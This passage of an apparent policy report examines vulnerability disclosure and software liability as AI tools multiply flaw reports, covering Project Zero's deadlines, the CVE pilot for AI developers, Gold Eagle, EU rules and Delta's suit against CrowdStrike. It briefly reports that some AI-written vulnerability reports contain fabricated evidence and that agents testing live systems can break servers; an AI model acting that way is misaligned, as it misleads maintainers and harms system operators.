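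Legislators could protect a careful finder from criminal prosecution but still make the finder pay under civil law for a server that the agent broke. Fear of prison would no longer put people off reporting, and finders would have a financial reason to limit their agents. The law would need to separate such damage from the cost of repairing the flaw itself, which is the cost Pfefferkorn objects to. Otherwise, vendors could bill people for reporting flaws. Even liability for real damage might deter hobbyists, since an hour's outage at a large hospital could cost more than a hobbyist owns. Insurance or a cap on damages would help, but the hospital would have to absorb any remaining loss.

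A hospital can avoid much of this by offering a copy of the portal filled with invented patient records and asking finders to test that instead. An agent could then send its 5,000 requests without affecting anyone's care. Under a rule like the Dutch one, a finder who ignored the copy and attacked the live system would struggle to argue that no gentler method was available.

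## Changes to disclosure rules as reports multiply

A finder who has legal protection still has to decide how long to keep a flaw secret. The usual period is 90 days, which dates from when people found flaws by hand and reported a few at a time. AI creates reasons both to lengthen and to shorten it, because vendors with long queues of reports need more time to repair each flaw, while attackers with similar tools need less time to find it.

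### How the 90-day deadline works

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, sends the vendor a full technical description of each flaw and gives it 90 days to release a fix (Google Project Zero, 2019). The team had applied this deadline to 2,131 flaws by July 2025. If the vendor releases a fix in that time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details so that users can install the fix. A vendor that commits to releasing a fix within 14 days after the deadline can have the extra time. If there is no fix or extension by day 90, the team publishes the details anyway. If attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor gets seven days instead of 90.

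The team's researchers had spent more than a decade letting vendors choose the disclosure date. Many fixes took over six months, and vendors never fixed some flaws. Since February 2015, when the 14-day extension began, vendors have fixed 85% of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 12% within the extension. The team published the other 60 without a fix. The team had no comparison group, so vendors might have sped up for other reasons.

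Project Zero says some vendors prioritize its reports over others that came without a deadline. A deadline therefore works partly by moving a report ahead of those without one, and it can't do that once every report has one.

### What a flood of reports does to it

Suppose a project's maintainers can fix five flaws a week, and a finder with an AI agent sends them 100 on the same day. After 90 days they have fixed about 64, and the finder publishes the other 36, where attackers can read them. With a 30-day deadline they have fixed about 21, and the finder publishes 79 unfixed flaws. The shorter deadline helps only if it makes the maintainers work faster, and many, like curl's exhausted team, have no time to spare.

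The finder could send 20 reports a month instead. The maintainers would meet every deadline, but the last batch would wait on the finder's list for four months, and an attacker might find those flaws in the meantime. If an attacker has a 1% chance of finding a given flaw in any month, the chance of finding it during 90 days of secrecy is about 3%. At 10% a month, it is about 27%. Project Zero says it can't know how often attackers already have the flaws it reports, but that this happens regularly enough to affect its policy.

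There are signs that different people now find the same flaw more often. In July 2026 the organisation that runs the CVE catalogue held an online forum on AI and vulnerabilities, for which more than 700 people registered. Ken Williams of the software company Broadcom said there that companies may find a flaw themselves and then receive a report of it from an outsider months later, according to notes by the CVE Program (2026). If honest searchers keep finding the same flaws, attackers probably find them too. Other participants said that reports were arriving at ten times the old rate and that repairs were missing their deadlines.

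AI also weakens Project Zero's defence of publishing unfixed flaws. The team argues that this barely helps attackers, because a typical report covers only one step of an attack, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest could usually find flaws on their own. But Cybersecurity Dive reports that hackers can now use AI to write exploits for newly discovered flaws within minutes. Publishing an unfixed flaw on day 90 may therefore help people who could not have built the attack before.

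### An early notice that a report exists

Project Zero began a trial in July 2025 to shorten a different delay, which Willis (2025) calls the "upstream patch gap" in the team's announcement. When a chipmaker repairs a driver, the fix doesn't protect phone users until phone makers add it to their own updates. The team now publishes the vendor's name, the product, the date of the report and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw. A phone maker that sees its chip supplier listed then knows to ask about a fix. Google's AI system for finding flaws, Big Sleep, joined the trial, so the 90-day deadline and the early notice also apply to flaws it finds.

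Naming a product could help attackers a little. Willis calls the notice "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers", since everyone assumes that complex software has flaws. That argument was stronger when searching for flaws was expensive. Someone with an AI agent can use a list of components known to contain an unrepaired flaw to decide where to spend money on searching. But many of the listed components handle images or video, and attackers already search those.

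By 3 November, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, the public tracker for the trial, listed 107 reports from 2026. Vendors had fixed 57 of them, in a median of 42 days. Another 44 were open and within the deadline, and six had passed it without a fix. Five of those six were in Google's own Android and Pixel products, and two had been waiting since 17 March.

Of the 46 reports that were at least 90 days old, five (11%) had also gone past the 14-day extension, compared with 3% over the previous decade. The numbers are small and mostly reflect one company, which still misses deadlines in the policy it wrote.

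The tracker also shows that deadlines now cluster. The team sent Apple 22 reports over four days in late August. By 3 November Apple had fixed eight of them, and the deadlines for the other 14 all fell between 23 and 25 November. The trial has provided less information about when fixes reach users. For 46 of the 57 fixes, the tracker lists the date the first device was protected as "unknown".

### Shorter deadlines from an AI developer

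Google has kept its 90-day disclosure deadline, but Anthropic's new limits of 30 and 45 days take effect in January. As a rough guide, vendors fixed 19 of the 57 flaws from Project Zero's tracker within 30 days and 29 within 45, so about half would have missed even the longer of Anthropic's limits. Vendors probably work to the deadline they have, so some of those fixes would have come sooner under a shorter one.

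An organization's size didn't determine how quickly it fixed flaws. The maintainers of FreeType, an open-source library for drawing text, fixed each of four flaws within four days. Samsung's mobile division took more than two months each to fix seven of its eight. This is probably partly because a library's maintainers can change the code directly, while a phone maker has to test an update on many devices. FreeType also received only four reports, so its speed is weak evidence of how volunteers would cope with 100.

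The new deadlines also depend on how serious a flaw is. Maintainers have rated far fewer of Anthropic's findings high or critical than its model did, so whether a project has 30 days or 45 can depend on who sets the rating. Maintainers are better placed to judge because they know how people use the software, but they have an interest in choosing the longer deadline.

Anthropic's case for speed is strongest for flaws that are easy to find and fix. Keeping them secret does little to protect users, and 30 days is enough to repair them. For a project with a long queue, a deadline that accounts for how many reports the finder has already sent would make more sense than one that starts afresh for each flaw. The finder, who has already studied the flaws, would then have to choose which matter most.

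### Reports that come with a test or a patch

Many organisations now want finders to do more of the work before they report a flaw. *Policy Pulse* argues that every program should require either a reproducer, meaning a test that triggers the flaw, or a patch. The July 2026 guide from CISA and its allies is less strict. It advises vendors to state what a report must contain, such as a proof of concept and an assessment of the flaw's impact, according to CPO Magazine.

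Speakers at the CVE Program's forum made similar requests on behalf of maintainers. Christopher Robinson of the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, asked for proofs of concept, tests and proposed patches where possible. Stig Palmquist asked for short reports, because real flaws are hard to spot in long AI-written ones.

Requiring a test makes sense because it takes the finder little effort and saves the maintainer much time. Erick Galinkin of the chipmaker Nvidia told the forum that some AI-written reports contain fabricated evidence. A maintainer who can run the test finds out in minutes whether the flaw is real, however convincing the report looks.

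Requiring a patch makes less sense. Williams warned that AI tools can find a real flaw and still propose a weak fix. Chris Nims of the bank Capital One reported that about 80% of AI-written fixes needed no changes from a person, but the bank's own engineers were there to review each one. An outsider who found a flaw in a compiled program doesn't have the source code to patch.

Even testing for a flaw can be a legal problem when the software runs on someone else's computer, as with a flaw that shows one patient another's records. A hospital that requires such a test as proof should therefore authorize it in its policy, or accept a description of the flaw and have its own staff check it.

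### What governments have told vendors

The July guide also advises vendors to acknowledge a report within two or three business days, publish a contact address in a standard file on their websites, and assign CVE identifiers even to flaws their own staff find, according to *Policy Pulse*. It also recommends dropping confidentiality terms that would stop a researcher from ever publishing. Bug bounty programs such as McKesson's currently impose such terms.

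The guide is only advice, and at least one large vendor is moving away from part of it. Cisco now groups related bugs under a single "umbrella" identifier, which takes the severity score of the worst one. This saves work for Cisco and for customers who would install one update anyway. But the number of identifiers then understates the number of flaws, and people who find a flaw may struggle to get credit for it.

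A defence bill in Congress would go further for some federal contractors. The House of Representatives passed it in July by 216 votes to 212. One section directs regulators to require that certain contractors be able to receive reports of flaws in the federal systems they run. According to *Policy Pulse*, the Senate's version had no such section in August, and a nearly identical proposal had failed in an earlier round of negotiations between the two chambers. The section would not give people permission to test the systems for flaws.

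### AI developers and the CVE catalogue

Only approved organisations, called numbering authorities, can assign CVE identifiers. On 28 July 2026 the CVE Program gave Anthropic and OpenAI that role for six months, in a pilot closed to anyone else. According to the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, the reason is that AI companies may find more flaws than the existing process can handle.

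The pilot adds conditions to the ordinary rules. The developers must supply reproducible evidence, have a person validate each finding, and propose a fix where feasible unless the maintainers don't want one. They can't number flaws in the products of a vendor that assigns its own identifiers. They also shouldn't number flaws that matter only in unsupported or unrealistic setups, which should keep some trivial findings out of the catalogue.

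If a vendor isn't a numbering authority, the developer must tell the vendor that it can choose who assigns the identifier. If nobody has assigned one after 72 hours, the developer may do so and publish the record. This could be hard on volunteer maintainers, who are the least likely to be numbering authorities. A maintainer could return from a long weekend to find a public record of a flaw that has no fix. The pilot also requires developers to warn vendors before publishing and to avoid exposing unrepaired flaws where they can. The 72-hour limit therefore probably determines only who assigns the identifier, but the rules don't make this explicit.

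The program also recommends that the developers search products whose vendors don't respond to reports and products that no longer have a bug bounty. Outside finders have had the least encouragement to search these products. The recommendation doesn't authorize anyone to test a live system, so it will mostly lead the developers to neglected software that they can run themselves.

### Gold Eagle

The US government has also set up a central place to report flaws found with AI. President Trump ordered its creation in June 2026, and the White House (2026) announced it in July as Gold Eagle. The Treasury Department leads it, with CISA and the Department of War. Gold Eagle is supposed to stop organisations from scanning the same software twice, check and merge incoming reports, and help decide which flaws to fix first.

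Anyone can submit a report through VINCE, an online platform run by Carnegie Mellon University, according to Cybersecurity Dive. VINCE already handled CISA's disclosure cases. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that Gold Eagle adds capacity for AI-scale reporting but doesn't replace vendors' own disclosure programs.

A month after the launch, the government had published little about how Gold Eagle worked, and experts interviewed by Cybersecurity Dive were doubtful. Katie Moussouris, who runs the consultancy Luta Security, said that coordinating scans "only works on the people inside the tent", because researchers elsewhere will scan what they like. Moussouris also thought that CERT/CC, the university's coordination centre, had too few analysts, so reports could wait for weeks or months. Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the company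 Corridor, saw no need for a new body because the private sector was already doing the job and Congress had assigned the government's role to CISA.

The industry has built its own versions. For open-source software, the Linux Foundation runs Akrites and the security company Chainguard runs Athena. A finder with 100 unchecked reports now has several places to send them, and could add to the duplication by using more than one.

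Gold Eagle could help most at the two ends of the process where the delays are worst. If its staff check and merge reports first, volunteer maintainers will have less to read. If it tells power companies and hospitals which patches to install first, more repairs will reach working systems. Dan Lorenc, who runs Chainguard, thought telling people about a flaw and what to do about it was an important job for government. Moussouris suggested that Treasury record a baseline now, because without one nobody will be able to tell whether the project helped.

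### Europe's duty to report exploited flaws

Since 11 September 2026, the EU has required manufacturers to report any flaw in their products that attackers are actively exploiting, under Article 14 of its Cyber Resilience Act, which also sets security standards for products. Manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report on a 14-day timetable. The reports go to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and to a national incident response team. The duty covers products already on the EU market as well as new ones, according to *Policy Pulse*.

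This duty won't do much to reduce the repair backlog, because it applies only to flaws that have been attacked, and by the middle of 2026 very few of the flaws found with AI had been. Limiting the duty in this way spares the authorities many minor reports and keeps the focus on flaws that are doing harm.

Article 14 gives outside finders no duties or rights. The platform opened without a way to submit voluntary reports, so finders couldn't use it to tell ENISA about unexploited flaws. It also had no automatic connection to companies' own systems, so staff have to fill in a web form, possibly at the weekend.

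A finder can still trigger the reporting process. If someone studying a home router's firmware finds that criminals are already using a flaw in it and tells the maker, the maker has to inform the authorities within a day, which makes the report much harder to ignore. A hospital that wrote its own portal probably isn't selling a product, so it probably doesn't have this duty.

### Protection for those who share information

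Companies sometimes keep quiet about flaws and attacks because they fear the information will be used against them. The main US remedy is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. According to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, the act protects companies from liability for sharing threat information with the government or each other, monitoring networks and using defensive measures. It also offers some protection from antitrust law and regulators. Gold Eagle relies on these protections.

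Congress has repeatedly extended the law for short periods. Its protections lapsed in January 2026, resumed in February, and are due to end on 11 December unless Congress acts again. The administration has asked for a ten-year renewal. *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that 35 industry groups pressed Congress in November to extend the protections. *Policy Pulse* argues that the repeated deadlines discourage sharing because companies' lawyers can't be sure the protections will last.

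On 7 December the White House issued a memorandum as a temporary fix in case Congress doesn't renew the law, according to The News International's *White House sends urgent message to private sector over cyber threat information* (2026). Geller's *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing* (2026) reports that the memorandum directs agencies to "immediately review their existing policies and authorities" on vulnerabilities, incidents and reporting. Agencies have 12 months to encourage voluntary reports and propose ways to reduce the liability that reporting brings. Companies would still have to repair the flaws they report, according to Stan's *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat* (2026).

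The 2015 law does little for an outside finder. It protects sharing, so it might help someone whom a vendor sued for telling the government about a flaw, but it doesn't make the testing that found the flaw lawful. If a finder entered a hospital portal without permission and reported the flaw through VINCE, the hospital could still sue over the access, and the report would be evidence of that access.

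The memorandum could matter more. A Korean news report drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, *美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진* (정, 2026), describes it as covering individuals as well as companies that find a flaw and voluntarily report it to help repair or prevent damage. An agency could respond by promising not to act against them. The Justice Department already has a similar policy for good-faith research, so the main gain would come from regulators that have no such policy.

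Like the Justice Department's policy, the memorandum can't stop a vendor from suing, and a later president could withdraw it. Any promise would also depend on what agencies do over the next year. For now, finders would be safer treating it as an invitation to report than as a legal defence.

### When the government holds the list

Central reporting is especially useful when a flaw affects many vendors at once. Someone who finds a flaw in a library used by hundreds of router makers can't write to them all, and may not know who they are. A coordinator can notify them together, so that the first company to publish a fix doesn't expose the others.

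The same arrangement creates a list of unrepaired flaws that attackers would want. Moussouris called it "a juicy target for adversaries", who could break into one database instead of attacking more than a thousand projects. The list grows as AI finds more flaws and slow repairs leave them on it for longer.

Germany's plan to pass flaws known to the BSI to its foreign intelligence service, the BND, suggests that governments may also want to use the flaws themselves. According to press accounts cited by *Policy Pulse*, the BSI would have to pass on what it knows about how a flaw works "immediately". The BND would know of some flaws well before the vendor could fix them. If that discouraged people from reporting flaws, both agencies would learn of fewer.

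The United States has a similar problem. Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* lists the director of the National Security Agency among the clearinghouse's members, and that agency gathers foreign intelligence as well as defending American systems. The White House describes Gold Eagle purely as a way to repair flaws, and nothing public suggests that it supplies them to spies, but finders cannot verify this. A published rule against using the reports for attacks would deprive the government of some intelligence, but it would give finders a reason to send their best discoveries.

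Most finders can avoid the question by writing to the vendor first and going to the government only if the vendor doesn't answer or the flaw affects many products. Lorenc expects most people to use Gold Eagle this way. Finders in Belgium and Portugal don't have that choice if they want legal protection. For them, a rule that kept unrepaired flaws away from the intelligence services would be part of the safe harbor.

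## Who pays for insecure software

Deadlines and reporting rules put pressure on a vendor once someone has found a flaw. A vendor that also had to pay for the damage its flaws cause would have a reason to look for them itself. American vendors seldom pay for that damage. In the Federalist Society's *Liability in the Digital Ecosystem* (2023), a debate between two lawyers, Paul Rosenzweig of George Washington University said that software makers in practice faced "no liability at all". That is nearly true of customers' lawsuits over break-ins, but it leaves out regulators, government contracts and the duties of the organisations that run the software.

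### Why a breached customer seldom recovers

Suppose criminals get in through a flaw in a hospital's patient portal, lock the records and demand a ransom. The hospital refuses to pay, loses $5 million to emergency repairs and cancelled appointments, and sues the company that wrote the portal.

The company's lawyers will start with the licence. Most software licences provide the product "as is" and disclaim responsibility for failures. Business contracts usually also exclude indirect losses, such as lost income, and cap liability for other losses, often at about what the customer pays in a year. If the hospital pays $200,000 a year, a cap like that would let it recover at most 4% of its loss. American commercial law generally allows these terms if the wording is clear.

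The hospital might instead sue for negligence under tort law, which covers civil wrongs that don't depend on a contract. But under the economic loss rule, someone who has lost only money, without an injury or damaged property, generally can't recover it in tort. Courts disagree about whether erased data counts as damaged property. The rule keeps a business from using a lawsuit to shift back a risk it accepted in a contract, and it keeps a company from being liable to everyone who lost business because of one mistake. The rule would not block a claim by a patient whom doctors injured because they couldn't open the records, and that patient never signed the licence.

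The company will also say that the criminals caused the loss. But a crime doesn't always excuse a careless party, particularly one that should have foreseen it, and anyone who puts medical records online should expect attempts to steal them. The hospital will find it harder to prove that the criminals used this flaw and not a stolen password, because intruders often delete the logs that would show it. If the company had released a fix that the hospital hadn't installed, much of the blame shifts to the hospital.

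Finally, the hospital has to prove that the company was careless, and neither Congress nor the courts have settled how careful a software company must be. A flaw alone is weak evidence of carelessness, since every large program has flaws. Schneier describes a paper in which the lawyer Jim Dempsey examines warranty, negligence and product liability and finds that each leaves open the same question, "How buggy is too buggy?"

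Claimants do better where a statute determines who bears the loss. In a case Rosenzweig mentions, thieves used stolen login details to take money from a construction company's bank account. State commercial law protected the bank only if its security was "commercially reasonable", and in 2012 the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, ruled that it was not.

### Delta against CrowdStrike

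Delta Air Lines' suit against the security company CrowdStrike, the best-known American case over faulty software, involves no criminal, so it should be easier to win than the hospital's. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a defective update to its Falcon software that crashed more than eight million Windows computers. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights, reset 40,000 servers by hand and put its losses at over $500 million, according to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* (2025). CrowdStrike's president said publicly that the company had done something "horribly wrong".

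Delta sued in a Georgia state court that October. The companies' 2022 contract caps liability and excludes indirect losses, and CrowdStrike argued that Delta was trying to get around those limits by turning a breach of contract into tort claims, as NBC Philadelphia reported. In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe rejected Delta's arguments against applying the economic loss rule. She wrote that both companies were sophisticated and could have agreed to avoid the rule.

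Ellerbe still let Delta pursue two tort claims. One is gross negligence, which in Georgia means failing to take even slight care. Delta says CrowdStrike barely tested the update and didn't release it in stages, and Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reports that the airline may now try to prove the claim. This matters because Georgia courts generally won't let a contract excuse gross negligence. If the contract's liability cap applies, CrowdStrike's lawyer expects the company to owe single-digit millions of dollars, less than 2% of what Delta says it lost.

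The other surviving claim is computer trespass. Delta says it had chosen not to receive automatic updates, so the update entered its computers without authorization. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* (2025) quotes Ellerbe's conclusion that Delta had "sufficiently alleged" that CrowdStrike did this knowingly. Lack of authorization, which exposes outsiders who find flaws to lawsuits, has here given a customer a way to sue a vendor. It won't help many other customers, because it only applies if the vendor sent something the customer had refused, so a hospital that bought a portal with a flaw already in it has no trespass claim.

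Delta's own conduct may also reduce any award. American and United were running almost normally within three days, while Delta took five. CrowdStrike blames the slower recovery on Delta's ageing systems and its refusal of help. According to Fortune (2024), Delta's chief executive said that CrowdStrike had offered only free consulting advice.

CrowdStrike (2026) told investors in June that the case was still in discovery, the stage at which the two sides exchange evidence. Nearly two years after the outage, no court had decided whether CrowdStrike was negligent.

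Stranded passengers had no contract with CrowdStrike, so the cap couldn't limit their claims. A federal court in Texas still dismissed their class action in June 2025, because Congress has barred state-law claims related to airline services. The court ruled that the bar applies even when the defendant is a software company, according to its order as quoted in CrowdStrike (2025). The Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, affirmed the dismissal in May 2026. The passengers, who allege stress and physical injuries, then asked all the court's judges to rehear the case (Chiem, 2026). This bar is specific to aviation, so it wouldn't apply to an injured patient who sued the maker of a portal.

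### What insecure software already costs

CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), a note in its annual report, and the June filing together show that the outage cost the company about $196 million up to April 2026, after insurance. Parametrix, a company that insures against technology outages, estimated that the crash cost the Fortune 500, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. CrowdStrike's expenses were less than 4% of that estimate.

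Even that share overstates what customers received, because the expenses include fees for lawyers and other professionals. CrowdStrike calls its settlement offers to customers immaterial and says its insurance will cover all of them. But the $196 million excludes the special packages it gave customers to keep their business. A few customers may also have recovered losses from other sources. Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says* reports an insurer's claim that third parties have already fully compensated United Airlines, though those third parties might be other insurers.

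So "no liability" was wrong by a few cents on the dollar in this case, but one case can't establish a general rate. Vendors face larger or more certain costs when the government takes action. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, treats a failure to take reasonable security measures as an unfair or deceptive practice. In 2016 it reached a settlement with ASUS over flaws in home routers, which required independent audits of the company's security for 20 years. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind, but it can seek penalties if the company later breaks the settlement.

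The False Claims Act punishes companies that cheat the federal government, and it lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the award. In 2019 Cisco paid $8.6 million to settle claims that it had sold government agencies video surveillance software with known flaws. A worker at one of its Danish partners had reported the flaws in 2008, and Cisco went on selling the software for years. In 2025 Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, paid $9.8 million over similar allegations. The government argued that Illumina's claims were false whether or not anyone had broken into the machines. Under that argument, the government doesn't have to prove what a criminal did, which is one of the hardest tasks for the hospital. But only sales to government count, and $9.8 million is a small sum for a company of Illumina's size.

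Operators face the broadest duties. After the 2024 outage, the US Transportation Department investigated Delta's treatment of passengers and has since closed the case, according to iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*. In December 2026, Delta's customers sued it over an attack that exposed about 433,000 records. *Delta hit by cyberattack; lawsuits claim passport info exposed* (Manins, 2026) reports that the first suits came about a week after a ransomware group announced the theft. Delta says the claims have no merit.

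California's privacy law makes such suits easier. As Simon and colleagues explain, it lets people claim $100 to $750 each when a business without reasonable security exposes their unencrypted data. An online shop that lost the records of 10,000 Californians could owe between $1 million and $7.5 million, even if none of them proved a loss. In the EU, managers of essential services can be personally liable for failures in managing cyber risk.

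These duties reach vendors only indirectly, because a company that writes a portal and hands it over doesn't hold the patients' data. A company that also hosts the portal may face some of an operator's duties. Simon and colleagues expect commercial customers to start demanding assurances about AI tools in their contracts. A large hospital chain could insist that its supplier scan the portal's code with an AI system every month, but a small hospital has to take the vendor's standard terms.

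### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU has gone further than the United States in making vendors compensate people. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet. Manufacturers are liable for harm from a defect even if they were not at fault. The rules cover products first placed on the market from 9 December 2026.

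Only individuals can claim compensation, so companies can't claim for their own losses. An insurer that has paid a victim can sue in the victim's place, and one claimant can act for a group. People can claim for death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. They can also claim for damage to property, unless they used it only for work, and for lost or corrupted data that they didn't use for work. Purely financial loss or loss of privacy alone doesn't give them a claim.

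The Directive doesn't cover most breaches. The hospital whose records criminals locked can't use it. Neither can a patient whose file leaked, because the Directive leaves leaks to data protection law, where the hospital is the more obvious defendant. A patient who was given the wrong drug because criminals had altered the records could sue the portal's maker. If the hospital had written the portal itself, it would probably count as the manufacturer, since the definition includes organisations that make a product for their own use. The owner of a hacked home router could claim the cost of recovering erased family photos, unless they could be restored for free, but couldn't claim for an emptied bank account.

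Within those limits, the Directive removes most of the obstacles that stop an American customer.

| Obstacle | Business suing a US vendor | Person harmed in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Licence terms | Courts usually enforce disclaimers and caps | Contract terms can't limit the vendor's liability |
| Purely financial loss | Little chance in tort, and a cap in contract | Not covered |
| A criminal used the flaw | The vendor can blame the criminal | The criminal's part doesn't reduce the vendor's liability |
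| How secure is secure enough | No settled standard | The safety the public is entitled to expect, including security rules that affect safety |

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But a court must presume a defect if the company withholds evidence it should have disclosed, or if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. It must also presume the defect or the link if the claimant shows it is likely and the technology's complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

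The Directive doesn't apply to open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. If a router maker builds such software into its product, the maker is liable for the flaws, not the volunteers who wrote it. This gives the maker a reason to check a library such as curl for flaws before shipping it.

EU liability rules give a vendor whose product could injure someone a good reason to search for flaws with AI. The vendor is liable whether or not it knew about a flaw, so it gains little by not looking. It can avoid liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time couldn't have revealed the defect. The EU's top court ruled in 1997 that this means the most advanced knowledge accessible, whatever the industry's usual practice. That defence would fail for a flaw that a widely available model finds overnight. It might be stronger if only a restricted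 model could find the flaw and the model's developer had refused the vendor access.

Outside reports also become less threatening, because the vendor was already liable before they arrived. But searching for flaws leaves records, which claimants can ask a court to order a company to disclose. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that many member states don't protect the communications of in-house lawyers. A vendor with a list of 500 unrepaired flaws from an AI scan would have to expect a claimant to read it.

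The new rules will also start unevenly. National parliaments have to write the Directive into their own law, and by late summer 2026 only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Reed Smith. Another twelve countries had drafts, and five, including Spain and Portugal, had made no known progress. People generally can't rely on an unimplemented directive against a private company, so a Spanish patient may have to wait for the new Spanish law, or argue that judges should interpret the old law in line with the Directive.

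### Security duties under the Cyber Resilience Act

Regulators, rather than victims, enforce the Cyber Resilience Act. Its duty to report exploited flaws began in September 2026, and most of its other duties begin on 11 December 2027. From then on, makers of connected hardware and software must ship products with no known exploitable flaws and fix without delay any flaws they discover. They must also test their products regularly, provide free security updates, normally for at least five years, and publish a disclosure policy with a contact address. Regulators can fine a company up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

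A ban on shipping *known* flaws could reward a company for not looking for them. The requirement to test regularly is meant to prevent that, but regulators will have to decide how much testing is enough. A yearly check with an old scanner and a continuous AI search might both count as regular. Guidance that listed AI search as part of good testing would probably spread its use more than the threat of a fine would, because companies follow checklists more readily than general duties.

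The Act also obliges a router maker to accept reports from strangers, but not to let them test its servers or to promise not to sue them. It doesn't cover most portals that a company runs purely as an online service, or a portal that a hospital writes for itself. Volunteers who publish open-source code without commercial aims have no duties under the Act, and foundations that support such projects have light duties and face no fines.

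After December 2027 the Act should also strengthen claims under the Product Liability Directive. For example, someone injured because their router let a criminal switch off a medical monitor could show that the router did not meet the Act's rules, and the court would then presume that it was defective.

Britain has a narrower law. Since April 2024, makers of connected consumer products have had to stop using universal default passwords, publish a contact for reporting flaws, and state how long they will provide security updates.

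### What became of the American plan

In March 2023 President Biden's National Cybersecurity Strategy proposed shifting liability for insecure software onto vendors. It argued that the market imposed too little cost on companies that sold vulnerable products. Responsibility, it said, belonged with those best able to prevent harm, not with users or with open-source developers whose code ends up in commercial products. The administration would work with Congress on a law that set a standard of care for secure development. Companies that met the standard would get a vendor safe harbor, meaning a shield against liability. One model was a framework of secure development practices from NIST, the US standards agency.

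Rosenzweig predicted three months later that Congress would have little appetite for the idea, and Congress had passed no such law when Biden left office in January 2025. President Trump then moved away from the idea. In June 2025 an executive order cancelled Biden's plan to make software companies send the government proof of their secure development practices. In January 2026 the White House budget office stopped requiring agencies to collect signed statements about those practices and let each agency decide whether to do so. This weakened the pressure from the False Claims Act, because companies that sign fewer statements make fewer false ones that they can be sued over.

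Rosenzweig thought state courts might act if Congress didn't, as they had with cars. In 1960 New Jersey's highest court refused to enforce a carmaker's disclaimer against an injured driver, because buyers had no chance to bargain over it. But that case involved an injury, so a court could follow it for an injured patient without helping the hospital that lost $5 million.

The effect of a vendor safe harbor on AI searches for flaws would depend on its conditions. NIST's framework already calls for vendors to keep looking for flaws after release and to have a disclosure policy. If the safe harbor required both, vendors that wanted its protection would probably do both, at least on paper. Congress could also limit it to companies that authorize good-faith testing, which would protect the people who find flaws as well as the vendors. But the conditions would become outdated: a standard written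 in 2023 would not have mentioned AI agents, and a vendor that followed it in 2026 could keep its protection while ignoring the best available way to find its flaws.

Dempsey objects to the process standard for a different reason. A company can follow every recommended step and still ship a dangerous product, so Dempsey argues that liability should start from the product and consider the company's process only in the safe harbor.

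### Negligence, known flaws and ignored reports

Congress or a state could make vendors liable for negligence and override the disclaimers. Rosenzweig favours something like this and notes that most other American businesses face such liability. Juries would then decide case by case what a reasonable vendor does, and AI changes the answer because it makes searching for flaws cheap. Carlini and colleagues spent under $20,000 on a thousand runs searching OpenBSD for flaws. A lawyer for a hospital that lost $5 million could ask why the vendor hadn't spent $20,000 on a similar search. Simon and colleagues expect plaintiffs to use the availability of AI tools in this way even under present law.

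A negligence rule can leave a vendor worse off for finding more flaws than it can fix in time. If an AI search turns up 300 flaws and the vendor repairs 100 before criminals use one of the others, its records show that it knew about that flaw. A competitor that never searched can plead ignorance. The rule encourages searching only if courts also treat failure to search as careless, and vendors will doubt that until courts have ruled that way in a few cases. Outside reports also create a record of what the vendor knew, so a nervous vendor might prefer not to receive any.

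Dempsey's proposal avoids much of this uncertainty by sorting flaws into three groups. A vendor would be liable for easy flaws that it should have found and fixed, but not for flaws it couldn't reasonably have found. Courts would judge those in between, with a safe harbor to limit the vendor's exposure. The first group would come from existing catalogues of common mistakes, such as the list of software weaknesses that the nonprofit MITRE keeps for the US government. If liability for that group were strict, a vendor would pay for such flaws however careful it had been, and could avoid the cost only by finding and fixing them first. Of the American proposals, this one gives vendors the strongest reason to run AI searches. It would also make an outsider's report useful to the vendor, at least if the vendor could repair the flaw before anyone exploited it.

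A commenter on Schneier's account of the proposal pointed out that knowing about a kind of flaw doesn't mean being able to find every instance of it. The OpenBSD flaw supports this, because arithmetic overflow is a textbook mistake and this one still went unnoticed for 27 years. Better tools weaken the objection every year by making more flaws of familiar kinds easy to find. A list of easy flaws would therefore need regular revision, and a vendor could fairly ask to be judged by the list in force when it released the software.

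A more modest rule would make a vendor liable for harm from a flaw only if, before the harm occurred, the vendor had received a credible report of the flaw and had done nothing about it within a reasonable time. Proof would be much simpler, since the report would show what the vendor knew and when. The US Federal Trade Commission used part of this idea in its 2013 case against the phone maker HTC, when it listed the company's lack of a process for handling outsiders' reports among its security failures.

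This rule would not lead vendors to search their own code, and it might lead some to stop accepting reports. Legislators could prevent that by treating a report as received if the vendor offers no way to send one. They would also have to protect vendors from being overwhelmed by reports, since it would be harsh to make a vendor liable for one genuine flaw reported among dozens of weaker reports like those curl received. Counting only reports that come with a working test would help, but it would exclude many flaws in live portals.

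The rule would help outside finders more than the others, because a vendor that threatened to sue instead of fixing the flaw would create evidence against itself. However, the rule would not make their testing lawful.

### Cost, innovation, open source and insurance

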